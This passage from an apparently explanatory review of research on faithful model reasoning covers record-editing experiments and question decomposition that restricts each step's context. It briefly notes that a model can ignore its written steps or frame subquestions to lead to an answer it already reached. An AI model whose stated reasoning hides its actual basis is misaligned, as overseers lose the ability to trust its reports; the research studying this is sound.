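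Somov and colleagues later tested this dependence directly by editing the model's record in experiments with an external tool. The decisions usually changed to match the edits, even in grading and fact-checking, where the record requires judgment. This suggests the approach could be useful beyond mathematics, as long as a fixed rule can turn the record into a decision.

### Splitting the question

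In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model break a question into smaller ones, then use the answers to those to answer the original. In the strictest version, the model answered each smaller question in a separate context, without seeing the original. They found that decomposition improved several measures of faithfulness, and that accuracy sometimes approached that of ordinary written reasoning.

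This design restricts what the model sees at each step. A model given only "What is 604 + 40?" can't skip ahead to 647, because the 3 still to be added isn't in its input. If the earlier answer had been 704, the question would have been "What is 704 + 40?", and nothing in it would have led the model to answer 644. Each step must therefore take its inputs from the text of earlier steps, which *CASE* and Markovian training do not ensure.

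If the final stage includes the original question, the model can answer it without using the smaller answers, just as it can answer without using any other written step. A mask or a solver could prevent this.

Separate contexts also remove information that might have helped. Kontonis and colleagues' models did worse when they could use earlier reasoning only through the text of its summaries, although the models had not been trained under that condition. Splitting works best where each part is self-contained, as in arithmetic or looking up facts. It suits a diagnosis less well, because the meaning of one finding may depend on all the others. The model that writes the smaller questions also still receives the whole problem, so it can write questions that lead to an answer it has already reached.
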